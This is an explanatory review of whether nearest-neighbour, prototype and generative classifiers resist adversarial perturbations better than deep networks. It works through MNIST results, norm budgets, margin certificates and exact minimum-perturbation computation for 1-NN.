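# Are nearest-neighbour and prototype classifiers more robust to adversarial perturbation than deep networks? The evidence from MNIST and beyond

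## How these classifiers decide and how robustness is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small, well-chosen change to a picture that can make an image classifier label it wrongly. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) date the first systematic study of the effect to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to notice could change the label a deep neural network assigned. Much simpler classifiers, which label a picture by comparing it with stored or learned examples, have often needed larger perturbations before they failed on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) brought this comparison to wide attention in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*.

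A single number can't settle whether the simpler classifiers are more robust, partly because the result depends on how much an attacker may change the image. In one comparison by Schott and colleagues, an attacker could alter every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a network trained to resist attacks kept more of its accuracy than a model that rounds pixels to black or white. With a limit of 0.35, the rounding model would have done much better than the network.

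The comparison also depends on how the networks were trained. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested a related family of classifiers that score an input by adding up its weighted similarities to all the training examples. These kernel machines were about as accurate as networks on unaltered images. Under attack, they were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than networks with ordinary training. Compared with networks trained to resist attacks, they were roughly as accurate on some datasets and less accurate on others.

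### MNIST and four ways to label a digit

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9, handwritten by American census workers and high-school students. Each image is a greyscale grid of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as 784 numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in 784-dimensional space, and the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two points measures how much the images differ.

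Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a program first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, an attacker who may shift each pixel by at most 0.3 can flip only that 6%, or about 47 of the 784 pixels. With this rounding step, an ordinary network had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a strong gradient-based attack with that limit, which was about as good as the leading trained defence of the time. A high robustness score on MNIST can therefore be due more to the images' pixel values than to the classifier, which is a reason for caution in applying any MNIST result to photographs.

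The nearest-neighbour classifier, or 1-NN, needs no training. It measures the distance from a new image to each of MNIST's 60,000 training images and copies the label of the closest one. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) takes a majority vote among the k closest images, so with k = 5, three 4s and two 9s give the label 4.

A prototype classifier applies the 1-NN rule to a much smaller set of reference points, each with a fixed label. In learning vector quantisation (LVQ), the best-known family, the prototypes are free parameters, which training adjusts until, as far as possible, each training image is closer to a prototype of its own class than to any prototype of another class. A learned prototype need not match any real image. Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* that 1-NN is the prototype classifier whose prototypes are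 the whole training set, so anything proved about prototype classifiers in general also holds for 1-NN.

A convolutional network, by contrast, uses no stored images at test time. One of the MNIST networks that Tramèr and colleagues used is typical. Two layers each slide 64 filters, 5 by 5 pixels, across their input and pass on the strength of the match at every position. A layer of 128 units then combines the results, and a last layer produces one score per digit. A function called softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities, and the digit with the highest probability is the label. Training adjusts all the filter values and weights by gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that lower the error on the training images. A standard network is one trained this way on clean images only, with no defence.

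### Sizes, budgets and attacks

To say that one classifier needs a larger perturbation than another, one has to fix what "larger" means. Three measures, or norms, are in common use:

- The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the perturbation: square the change to each pixel, add up the squares and take the root.
- The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel.
- The L0 size is the number of pixels that change, however much each one changes.

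The L0, L2 and L-infinity norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Turning one black pixel white has size 1 in all three. Brightening 100 pixels by 0.1 each also has L2 size 1, but its L-infinity size is 0.1 and its L0 size is 100. A classifier can therefore be robust to large changes in a few pixels but not to small changes in many, or the reverse.

None of the three matches human perception closely. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this way of limiting an attacker highly restricted. They defend it because it is precise, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. But a classifier that withstands these limited attacks may still fail under other conditions. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees before attacking, accuracy fell to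 65% for both their rounding network and the leading trained defence, though rotation alone gave an error rate below 5%.

The budget, usually written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use under a given norm. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under *every* perturbation within the budget. Schott and colleagues set their MNIST budgets at 1.5 for L2, 0.3 for L-infinity and 12 pixels for L0.

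The other common measure, the median adversarial distance, does not require a fixed perturbation budget. It is the median, over all test images, of the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label, which is the perturbation size at which accuracy has fallen to one half. An image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as distance 0, and an image on which every attack fails counts as infinity. Using the median avoids choosing a budget that happens to favour one classifier, but it gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against perturbation size. Two classifiers with the same median can therefore differ a good deal in how many images they misclassify after very small changes.

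For most classifiers, nobody can compute either measure exactly, because that would require ruling out every perturbation within the budget, so researchers run attacks instead. The usual attack on networks is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes it for the L-infinity norm. The attacker computes how the network's error responds to each pixel, shifts every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the error, moves any pixel that has left the budget back within it, and repeats. Against an undefended network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the median image was misclassified after three steps at a budget of 4/255.

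A successful attack proves that a perturbation of that size is enough to change the classifier's decision, but a failed attack proves very little, because a better one might have succeeded. Attacks can therefore overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. The true robust accuracy is at most the accuracy measured under attack, and the true smallest perturbation is no larger than the smallest one found. The overestimate can be large. Khan and colleagues report that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, a set of four complementary attacks, and measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in 48 cases. In eight, the drop exceeded 30 percentage points.

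A frequent cause is gradient masking. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a model can lack useful gradients by design or by accident, so gradient-based attacks fail where a more sophisticated attack would succeed. The label 1-NN assigns stays constant as the image moves, then switches abruptly when a training image with a different label becomes the closest. PGD therefore has no gradient to follow, and PGD's failure alone is not evidence that 1-NN is robust.

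When a classifier has no usable gradients, an attacker can use a transfer attack, which computes a perturbation against a different model, the substitute, and tries it on the target. Schott and colleagues attacked a substitute with gradient methods, then searched along the resulting direction for the smallest multiple that fooled the target. This method can be applied to any classifier, but the direction is chosen for the substitute. If the target has different decision boundaries, the attacker may need a much larger perturbation in that direction than in a better one. Transfer attacks alone are therefore likely to overstate the robustness of a nearest-neighbour classifier when the substitute is a network.

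In adversarial training, each training step searches for a damaging perturbation of each training image within a chosen budget, then adjusts the network to lower its error on the perturbed image. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) formulates this as a min-max problem, in which the network's parameters are chosen to minimise the worst loss an attacker can cause. The resulting networks resist attacks far better than standard ones, but their robustness is not proven, and a stronger attack may still succeed. The search also makes training take much more compute. Hagai and Weiss (2024) stress in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* that the protection tends to be tied to the norm and budget used in training. Comparisons with standard and adversarially trained networks should be kept separate, because a classifier can be more robust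 than one kind and less robust than the other.

### The margin guarantee

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the label of a given image. It gives a lower bound on robustness, because the image may withstand larger perturbations than the proof covers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a verifier can prove robustness within the perturbation budget, and notes that accuracy under attack can never be lower than this. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) remark in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* that certificates do not depend on the current state of attacks.

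For 1-NN and prototype classifiers, a certificate follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. Suppose a correctly classified image x is at distance a from the nearest example of the right class and at a greater distance b from the nearest example of any wrong class. An attacker then moves x by a perturbation of length r.

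1. The right-class example that was a away is now at most a + r away.
2. Every wrong-class example was at least b away, so it is now at least b − r away.
3. The label stays the same as long as a + r < b − r, which rearranges to r < (b − a)/2.

Half the difference between the two distances is therefore a safe radius. Hagai and Weiss prove this for 1-NN, and Saralajew and colleagues prove it for prototype classifiers, where computing the radius takes one extra arithmetic operation once the distances are known. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) gives a counterpart for k-NN with plain Euclidean distance. A perturbation shorter than half the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th neighbour distances cannot change the set of k neighbours, so it cannot change the vote.

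A two-dimensional example illustrates the bound. The input is at (0, 0), the nearest right-class example is at (1, 0), the nearest wrong-class example is at (0, 3), and there are no other examples. No perturbation shorter than (3 − 1)/2 = 1 can change the label. Suppose an attacker moves the input straight towards the wrong-class example. At (0, 1), the right-class example is about 1.41 away and the wrong-class example is 2 away, so the label does not change. The two distances become equal at about (0, 1.33). The attack therefore gives an upper bound of about 1.33 on the distance to the boundary, while the certificate gives a lower bound of 1. The exact distance can also be computed, and is about 1.26.

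The certificate is smaller than the actual distance to the boundary here because the two examples lie in different directions from the input. If the right-class example were at (0, −1), directly opposite the wrong-class one, a push of length 1 would bring the input to the boundary. Because such arrangements exist, no formula that uses only a and b can guarantee a larger distance. Saralajew and colleagues call the bound tight in this sense.

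The guarantee has limits that matter for MNIST. The safe radius can be very small: if the nearest wrong-class example were 1.1 away instead of 3, the radius would shrink from 1 to 0.05. The guarantee also covers only perturbations measured in the classifier's own distance, as Voráček and Hein state explicitly. It can be converted from one norm to another, but it becomes much weaker. A change of at most 0.3 to each of 784 pixels has an L2 size of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, which Hagai and Weiss use as their L2 budget on MNIST. By the same conversion, an L2 certificate of 1 guarantees protection against L-infinity perturbations only up to 1/28, or about 0.036.

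A standard network comes with no such guarantee. Even when it gives one digit a much higher probability than the others, its layers may amplify a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the scores. Calculating a safe radius from the network's lead for that digit requires a limit on this amplification. The limit is called a Lipschitz constant, and it is the largest factor by which the network can increase the distance between two inputs. According to Khan and colleagues, computing it exactly is NP-hard (in practice, out of reach for all but small cases) even for networks with two layers. Voráček and Hein report that computing the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly is also feasible only for very small networks. For larger networks, researchers must use looser bounds, and they often train the network specially to make those bounds useful.

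## Six classifiers attacked on MNIST in 2018

Schott and colleagues set two conditions for calling MNIST solved. A classifier had to label at least 99% of clean digits correctly, and the smallest perturbations that fooled it had to make the image begin to look, to a person, like either of two digits. They argued that no neural network met both conditions in 2018, and tested six classifiers against a wide range of attacks to support this.

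### The classifiers and the attacks

Schott and colleagues included 1-NN as a baseline, which they described as "somewhat robust but not accurate". The second baseline was a standard four-layer convolutional network, which was accurate but not robust. The third classifier was an adversarially trained network from Aleksander Madry's group, the leading defence at the time, trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. The fourth was a new model called Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), which learns a model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model can best reproduce the input. The last two were variants of the standard network and of ABS that first round every pixel to 0 or 1.

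Some of the attacks, such as PGD, follow the classifier's gradients. Schott and colleagues also ran these attacks with estimated gradients, which they obtained by changing each pixel slightly in turn and recording how the class scores changed. Decision-based attacks need only the final label. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues introduced, scatters black and white pixels over the image until the label changes, then restores the original pixels one at a time wherever the label stays wrong. Schott and colleagues also used transfer attacks from a substitute network.

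1-NN produces a label but no scores, so Schott and colleagues scored each digit by the negative distance from the input to the closest training image of that digit. These scores change gradually as the pixels change, even where the label stays the same, so an attack can estimate gradients from them.

For each image, classifier and norm, they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack found. An attack that works well on only a few images can therefore still lower the combined figure.

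### Results under three norms

Each pair of figures below gives the median adversarial distance and then the accuracy at a fixed budget.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L2 (budget 1.5) | L-infinity (budget 0.3) | L0 (budget 12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Standard network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Standard network with rounding | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
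| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| ABS with rounding | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

1-NN did better than the standard network under all three norms. Its median distance was about a third larger under L2 and more than twice as large under L-infinity. Under L0 the medians differed by only one pixel, but 1-NN was 15 percentage points more accurate when the attacker could change 12 pixels. On clean images, however, it made more than three times as many mistakes as the standard network.

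How 1-NN compares with the adversarially trained network depends on the norm. Under L-infinity, the norm Madry's group had trained the network for, 1-NN was far less accurate, at 22% against 88%. It was slightly more robust under L2 and much more robust under L0, where changing a median of only 4 pixels made the network misclassify an image. The standard network took more changed pixels to fail, so adversarial training against one kind of perturbation seems to have made the network more vulnerable to another.

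The choice of measure can also change the ranking of the classifiers. ABS had a larger median L-infinity distance than 1-NN, but at a budget of 0.3 its accuracy was only 8%, compared with 22% for 1-NN. The adversarially trained network had 88% accuracy at 0.3, the budget used in its training, but only 50% at 0.34.

### How far the 1-NN figure depends on the attack

The median L2 distance of 1.5 for 1-NN combines the results of many attacks, most of which were much less effective on their own. The next table compares some of the L2 results for 1-NN with those for the adversarially trained network, again as median distance and accuracy at 1.5.

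| Attack | 1-NN | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer attacks | 5.4 / 90% | 3.7 / 94% |
| Pointwise Attack | 3.5 / 89% | 1.9 / 71% |
| Boundary Attack | 2.9 / 73% | 1.4 / 37% |
| PGD with estimated gradients | 1.7 / 62% | 3.4 / 88% |
| DeepFool with estimated gradients | 1.6 / 55% | 5.1 / 90% |
| All L2 attacks combined | 1.5 / 53% | 1.4 / 35% |

The transfer attacks alone would have given 1-NN a median of 5.4, more than three times the combined figure. DeepFool, the most effective single attack on 1-NN, treats the class scores as linear and steps to the point where two of them should become equal. It worked poorly on the adversarially trained network, against which the Boundary Attack was the most effective. 1-NN would have looked twice as robust as that network under the Boundary Attack alone, but less than a third as robust under DeepFool alone. Madry's group had earlier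 reported a median L2 distance above 5 for their network, and the Boundary Attack reduced that to 1.4.

The small L2 lead of 1-NN over adversarial training is therefore weak evidence. All the figures are upper bounds on robustness, and a better attack on 1-NN could reverse the order. For ABS, Schott and colleagues designed an attack that repeatedly moves the input 1% of the way towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class. They built nothing comparable for 1-NN, although an attacker can find the wrong-class examples among its stored images and could in principle calculate the smallest perturbation exactly. The lead over the standard network is larger, especially at a budget of 1.5, but a stronger attack on 1-NN could shrink it too.

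### Why rounding works under L-infinity

Rounding pixels to black or white raised the standard network's accuracy from 0% to 64% at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, without any adversarial training. Rounding undoes a change of 0.3 to any black or white pixel, so the attacker can flip only the grey pixels, which make up about 6% of the total. Changing those pixels was still enough to fool the network on about a third of the images.

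*Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes this as a simple "closed-form" solution to L-infinity robustness on MNIST, meaning that a programmer can write the defence by hand, without training. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) cites experimental evidence that adversarially trained networks learn something similar, namely filters that act as thresholds on MNIST. In its own experiments, putting a fixed thresholding layer in front of an otherwise ordinary network gave nearly the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1.

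Rounding doesn't help against L2 attacks. An attacker needs to raise a black pixel only to 0.5 for rounding to turn it white, so each flip takes a change of 0.5 instead of 1. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.5 can therefore flip nine black pixels, since √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5, and more if some pixels start out grey. At that norm, the network with rounding kept 3% accuracy, compared with 8% for the plain network, and rounding cut the accuracy of ABS from 80% to 39%.

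It is also unclear whether a classifier should ignore such large changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives pairs of MNIST images that people read as different digits but that become identical after rounding. Rounding its input makes a classifier resist changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel, but also forces it to give both images in each pair the same label.

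The worst result for 1-NN was 22%, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network. 1-NN compared raw grey values, while the network had probably learned some kind of threshold. Rounding the images would remove most of a 0.3 perturbation before 1-NN measured any distances, but Schott and colleagues did not test this. Part of the gap may therefore come from the lack of rounding rather than from the nearest-neighbour rule itself.

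### ABS as a search for the nearest prototype

ABS contains ten variational autoencoders, one per digit, each trained only on images of its own digit. A variational autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short code, here eight numbers, and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. ABS uses the encoders only in training, because an attacker could fool an encoder like any other network. To classify an image, it instead searches for a code for each digit by trying 8,000 random codes and improving the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.

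Up to a constant, the score of class c for an image x is

score(c) = max over z of [ −‖G(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

Here z is a code, G(z) is the image that the decoder for class c produces from it, and σ is a fixed number that sets the weight given to the difference between the two images. The penalty grows as the code moves away from typical values. The label is the class with the highest score. The variant with rounding also multiplies each score by a correction factor close to 1.

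Without the penalty, ABS would choose the class whose decoder can generate the image closest to the input in Euclidean distance. It would then be a prototype classifier whose prototypes are all the images its decoders can generate, rather than a finite list. 1-NN stores about 6,000 images per digit. A decoder can also generate shapes in between such images, which may be why ABS avoids most of the mistakes that 1-NN makes on clean digits.

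Without the penalties, the margin guarantee for prototype classifiers would also hold for ABS, with the closest reconstruction from each class in place of the closest prototype. With the penalties included, Schott and colleagues calculated a mean guaranteed L2 distance of 0.69 for ABS, compared with 0.48 for an earlier network with a guarantee. The calculation assumes that the search always finds the closest reconstruction, so the result is not a strict certificate. It is also far below 2.3, the median L2 distance of the adversarial examples found by attack.

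Schott and colleagues judged that the perturbed images also looked different from one classifier to another. Those that fooled the standard network looked almost unchanged, while those that fooled the adversarially trained network had visible but meaningless marks. Some of the images that fooled 1-NN were blends of two digits, and those that fooled ABS were often close to ambiguous to a person.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated images that one MNIST model classified as one digit and a second model classified as another, then asked 30 people to rate 720 of them, along with 100 ordinary test digits. Of nine models, ABS predicted the ratings best. These included a kernel density classifier, a soft form of nearest neighbour in which every training image of a class adds to the class's score and closer images count far more. When this classifier or ABS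 disagreed with a network trained only to separate the classes, even an adversarially trained one, the image almost always looked like the digit that the kernel classifier or ABS had predicted.

A robust classifier doesn't necessarily agree with people, however. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made similar images for four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and asked 60 participants to choose between two categories. On images designed to make one classifier disagree with another, each classifier matched a participant's choice 49 to 51% of the time, which is chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that participant's choice 85 to 87% of the time.

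### Generative classifiers after ABS

ABS did not work well on photographs. In a preliminary experiment, it reached only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that other classifiers built on variational autoencoders stayed below 50%.

In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) solved the accuracy problem with a better image model, which learns to turn noise into images step by step. Their classifier reached 95.04% on clean CIFAR-10 images, close to a comparable standard network. But when they attacked 216 images with PGD, it misclassified all of them, both at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and at an L2 budget of 0.5. They suggested that one reason might be that Euclidean distance is a useful measure of similarity between MNIST digits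 but not between photographs. If so, 1-NN on raw pixels should have the same problem. They also suspected that their model's code was too large, since it used as many numbers as the image has, while ABS describes a digit with eight.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, got much better results from a related method. Their classifier adds noise to the input, has a diffusion model predict that noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest prediction error. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 it kept 35.94% accuracy, compared with 0 to 8% for the earlier generative classifiers they tested. The one at 8% was a joint energy model, a network trained to model images as well as labels. In the study by Golan and colleagues, a model of this type had best matched human ratings on CIFAR-10.

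When Chen and colleagues first moved each input towards more probable images, accuracy under attack rose to 75.67%, nearly five points above the best adversarially trained network they tested. They measured this on 512 images with approximate gradients, because exact ones needed too much memory. For a shortened version of the method, they could run both kinds of attack, and accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with approximate ones. They took this similarity, and the low randomness of the gradients, as evidence against gradient masking. Defences of this kind still call for caution. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences because it could not obtain the true gradients.

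Chen and colleagues also derived how their classifier would behave with a perfectly fitted diffusion model. It would favour the class whose real examples lie closest to the input, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. This ideal classifier kept 100% accuracy under attack, but they had fitted it to the test images as well as the training images, so its examples included the unperturbed original of every attacked image. A 1-NN classifier that stored the test set would have the same advantage, so the 100% is weak evidence of accuracy under attack on new images.

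Work from 2025 and 2026 has not displaced adversarial training. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) finds that joint energy models are still significantly less robust than adversarially trained networks. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports meaningful robustness from small classifiers on top of a frozen diffusion model, but less than the best adversarially trained networks achieve. Much of the recent interest in generative classifiers concerns natural changes in the data rather than adversarial perturbations. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), for instance, reports advantages when test images differ from the training images in realistic ways.

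These classifiers also require much more computation, because they must evaluate every class separately. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, measured about 415 trillion operations per image for a diffusion classifier on 100 ImageNet classes. A standard network needed 7.8 billion and was slightly more accurate. Their alternative, which builds images from coarse to fine, cut the computation 89-fold at 89.3% clean accuracy, but it lost the diffusion classifier's advantage on sketches. Diffusion models now contribute to robustness by helping to train other classifiers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, rely on adversarial training, which diffusion models can strengthen by supplying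 extra images and internal representations for the network to learn from.

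## Computing the smallest perturbation that fools a nearest-neighbour classifier

The 2018 attacks reduced the accuracy of 1-NN to 53% at an L2 budget of 1.5, and a better attack might have reduced it further. Nobody can rule out that possibility for a large network, but researchers have since worked out how to calculate the smallest successful perturbation exactly for 1-NN, so it is possible to check how close the 2018 attacks came to it.

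### Early attacks on a classifier without gradients

A 1-NN classifier provides no useful gradient for an attack, because its label is constant within each training image's Voronoi cell, the region of space closer to that image than to any other training image. A gradient attack therefore has to use a smoother function in place of the classifier, and the quality of its perturbations is limited by how well that function approximates the classifier.

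Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used a version of 1-NN in which every training image adds a weight of e^(−d²) to the score for its own label, where d is its distance from the input. The closest images contribute most, but the scores still change gradually with the pixels. They attacked this version with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel once, by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the error.

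Papernot and colleagues then tested perturbations made for one kind of MNIST classifier on other kinds. These fooled networks and 1-NN considerably less often than logistic regression, support vector machines and decision trees. Perturbations also transferred less readily between 1-NN classifiers with different training images than between networks, which they suggested could simply be because 1-NN lacks gradients. If so, the result reflects a weakness of the attack and is little evidence of how close the nearest wrong-class cell is.

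Imitating 1-NN with a network has a similar problem. The substitute networks gave the same label as 1-NN on 82 to 86% of the test images, but classifiers that agree on ordinary digits can still have different boundaries. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKnn*, observed that existing attacks on k-NN either needed large perturbations or did not work for large k. They trained a differentiable network block to approximate the output of k-NN and used it to find smaller perturbations.

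A simpler method is to move the input straight towards a wrong-class training image until the label changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* that the shortest perturbation found this way can be longer than the true minimum by an arbitrarily large factor. Some researchers had believed that the smallest perturbation always lay on one of these straight lines.

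### The boundary between two training images

Take an input z, a right-class training image w₊ and a wrong-class training image w₋. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, and wants the result to be at least as close to w₋ as to w₊:

‖z + δ − w₋‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − w₊‖²

Both sides contain ‖δ‖² when expanded, so that term cancels. What remains is

δ · (w₋ − w₊) ≥ (‖z − w₋‖² − ‖z − w₊‖²) / 2

This condition is linear in δ, so the boundary is flat. It is the hyperplane that cuts the line between the two training images in half at a right angle. The shortest way to reach it is to move in the direction from w₊ to w₋, which is usually not the direction from the input to w₋. The L2 distance to the boundary is

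(‖z − w₋‖² − ‖z − w₊‖²) / (2‖w₊ − w₋‖)

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the input was at (0, 0), the right-class example at (1, 0) and the wrong-class example at (0, 3). The squared distance from the input is 1 to the right-class example and 9 to the wrong-class one. The two examples are √10 ≈ 3.162 apart, so the boundary is (9 − 1)/(2 × 3.162) = 1.265 from the input. The attacker reaches it at (−0.4, 1.2), moving slightly away from the right-class example as well as towards the wrong-class one.

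The margin guarantee gave only 1 for the same example. Writing a for the distance to w₊, b for the distance to w₋ and D for the distance between them, the formula becomes

(b² − a²) / 2D = (b − a)/2 × (a + b)/D

The first factor is the margin guarantee. The second is at least 1, because D can't exceed a + b, and it equals 1 only when the input lies on the line segment between the two examples. If both examples lie in the same direction from the input, at distances 1 and 2, the boundary is 1.5 away but the margin guarantee is only 0.5.

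### From one boundary to a whole cell

To fool 1-NN, the perturbed input must be closer to a wrong-class image w₋ than to every right-class image, of which MNIST has about 6,000 per digit. Crossing the boundary between w₋ and one right-class image is not enough, because another right-class image may now be the closest. Wang and colleagues look for the shortest δ that satisfies the linear condition for all the right-class images at once. This is a quadratic program, since it minimises a squared length subject to linear constraints. Solving it for each wrong-class image and taking the shortest δ gives the exact minimum perturbation.

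Adding a second right-class example at (−1, 0) to the two-dimensional case shows why an attack must satisfy all the constraints at once. The point (−0.4, 1.2) no longer fools the classifier, since it is about 1.34 from the new example and 1.84 from the wrong-class one. The attacker now has to go to (0, 1.333), where the boundaries with both right-class examples meet. The wrong-class cell is therefore 1.333 away, even though each boundary on its own is only 1.265 away. On MNIST, an average of about 50 such boundaries meet at the nearest point of a cell.

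One could also construct the complete Voronoi diagram and measure the distance to each cell, but the construction time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and MNIST has 784. Solving the quadratic programs takes polynomial time and doesn't require the diagram. In contrast, finding the smallest perturbation is NP-hard for networks with rectified linear units, the most common kind, and for ensembles of decision trees.

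The advantage depends on the classifier comparing images by L2 distance. Voráček and Hein prove that if it uses L1 or L-infinity distance instead, finding the smallest L2 perturbation that fools it is NP-hard too.

### The primal-dual method and its results on MNIST

With about 54,000 wrong-class images for each test digit, solving every program would still take too long. A commercial solver needed 20 seconds for a single program with 6,000 training images. Wang and colleagues avoid most of the work as follows:

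1. Sort the wrong-class images by their distance from the input.
2. Solve the program for the closest one. The solution is a working attack, so its length is an upper bound on the minimum.
3. For the next image, calculate the distance to a few of its boundaries with right-class images. The cell can't be closer than the farthest of these.
4. If that distance exceeds the best attack so far, skip the image. Otherwise solve its program and keep the result if it is shorter.
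5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the remaining images.

Checking only eight images of the correct class in step 3 left an average of 2.53 programs to solve per test digit, compared with 25.49 without the sorting.

For the programs that remain, the method solves an equivalent "dual" problem, which has one non-negative variable for each right-class image. In the optimal solution, a variable is zero unless its image's boundary passes through the nearest point. Only about 50 variables are non-zero, so the solver starts with every variable at zero and repeatedly adjusts the one expected to improve the solution most. In a test with a tenth of the training images, this solver was more than 60 times as fast as standard ones.

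The dual problem also provides certificates. Any allowed values of the dual variables give a lower bound on the distance to a cell, and any point inside the cell gives an upper bound. At the optimum the two are equal. If only one variable per cell is non-zero, the lower bound is the distance to one of the cell's boundary hyperplanes, which can be computed without optimisation. The certificate is then found by computing the distance to the farthest boundary of each wrong-class image's cell and taking the smallest of these distances.

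Wang and colleagues compared these methods with earlier attacks on 100 correctly classified MNIST digits.

| Method | Mean L2 size | Time for 100 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane certificate (lower bound) | 1.370 | 102 s |
| Exact minimum | 1.491 | 178 s |
| Ten closest wrong-class images only | 1.491 | 108 s |
| Closest wrong-class image only | 1.530 | 44 s |
| Gradient attack on smoothed 1-NN | 1.616 | 164 s |
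| Straight line, best of ten wrong-class images | 1.755 | 512 s |
| Straight line, one wrong-class image | 1.851 | 145 s |
| Straight line towards the mean of another class | 4.561 | 41 s |

The attack towards a class mean would have made 1-NN look three times as robust as it is. The attack on smoothed 1-NN, which follows the idea of Papernot and colleagues, found perturbations that were on average only 8% longer than the smallest ones, so a smooth replacement can work well if it closely resembles the real classifier. The certified lower bound reached 92% of the exact value.

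### Why many small changes can fool 1-NN

The same linear condition gives the smallest L-infinity perturbation. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε makes the most progress by moving every pixel the full ε towards its value in w₋ and away from its value in w₊. The progress is then ε times the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the two images, which is their L1 distance. The boundary is therefore at L-infinity distance

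(‖z − w₋‖² − ‖z − w₊‖²) / (2‖w₊ − w₋‖₁)

The L-infinity formula differs from the L2 formula only in its denominator, which uses the L1 distance between the examples. In the two-dimensional case with one right-class point, that distance is 1 + 3 = 4, so the L-infinity distance is 8/(2 × 4) = 1. The attacker moves the input to (−1, 1), which is equally far from both examples.

The distances 1 and 1.265 are close because the example has only two coordinates. Images have hundreds of pixels, and when a difference is spread over many of them, its L1 norm is much larger than its L2 norm. Suppose that w₊ and w₋ differ by 1 in each of 100 pixels and are identical elsewhere. Their L2 distance is 10 and their L1 distance is 100. If their squared distances from the input differ by 30, the boundary is 30/20 = 1.5 away in L2 but only 30/200 = 0.15 away in L-infinity. Both figures describe the same perturbation,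 a shift of 0.15 in each of the 100 pixels. Attacks on 1-NN in 2018 gave similar median distances, 1.5 in L2 and 0.19 in L-infinity.

Euclidean distance adds up the contributions of all pixels, so shifting many pixels slightly in the right direction can change which image is closest. This explains how 1-NN could do fairly well under L2 in 2018 but keep only 22% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

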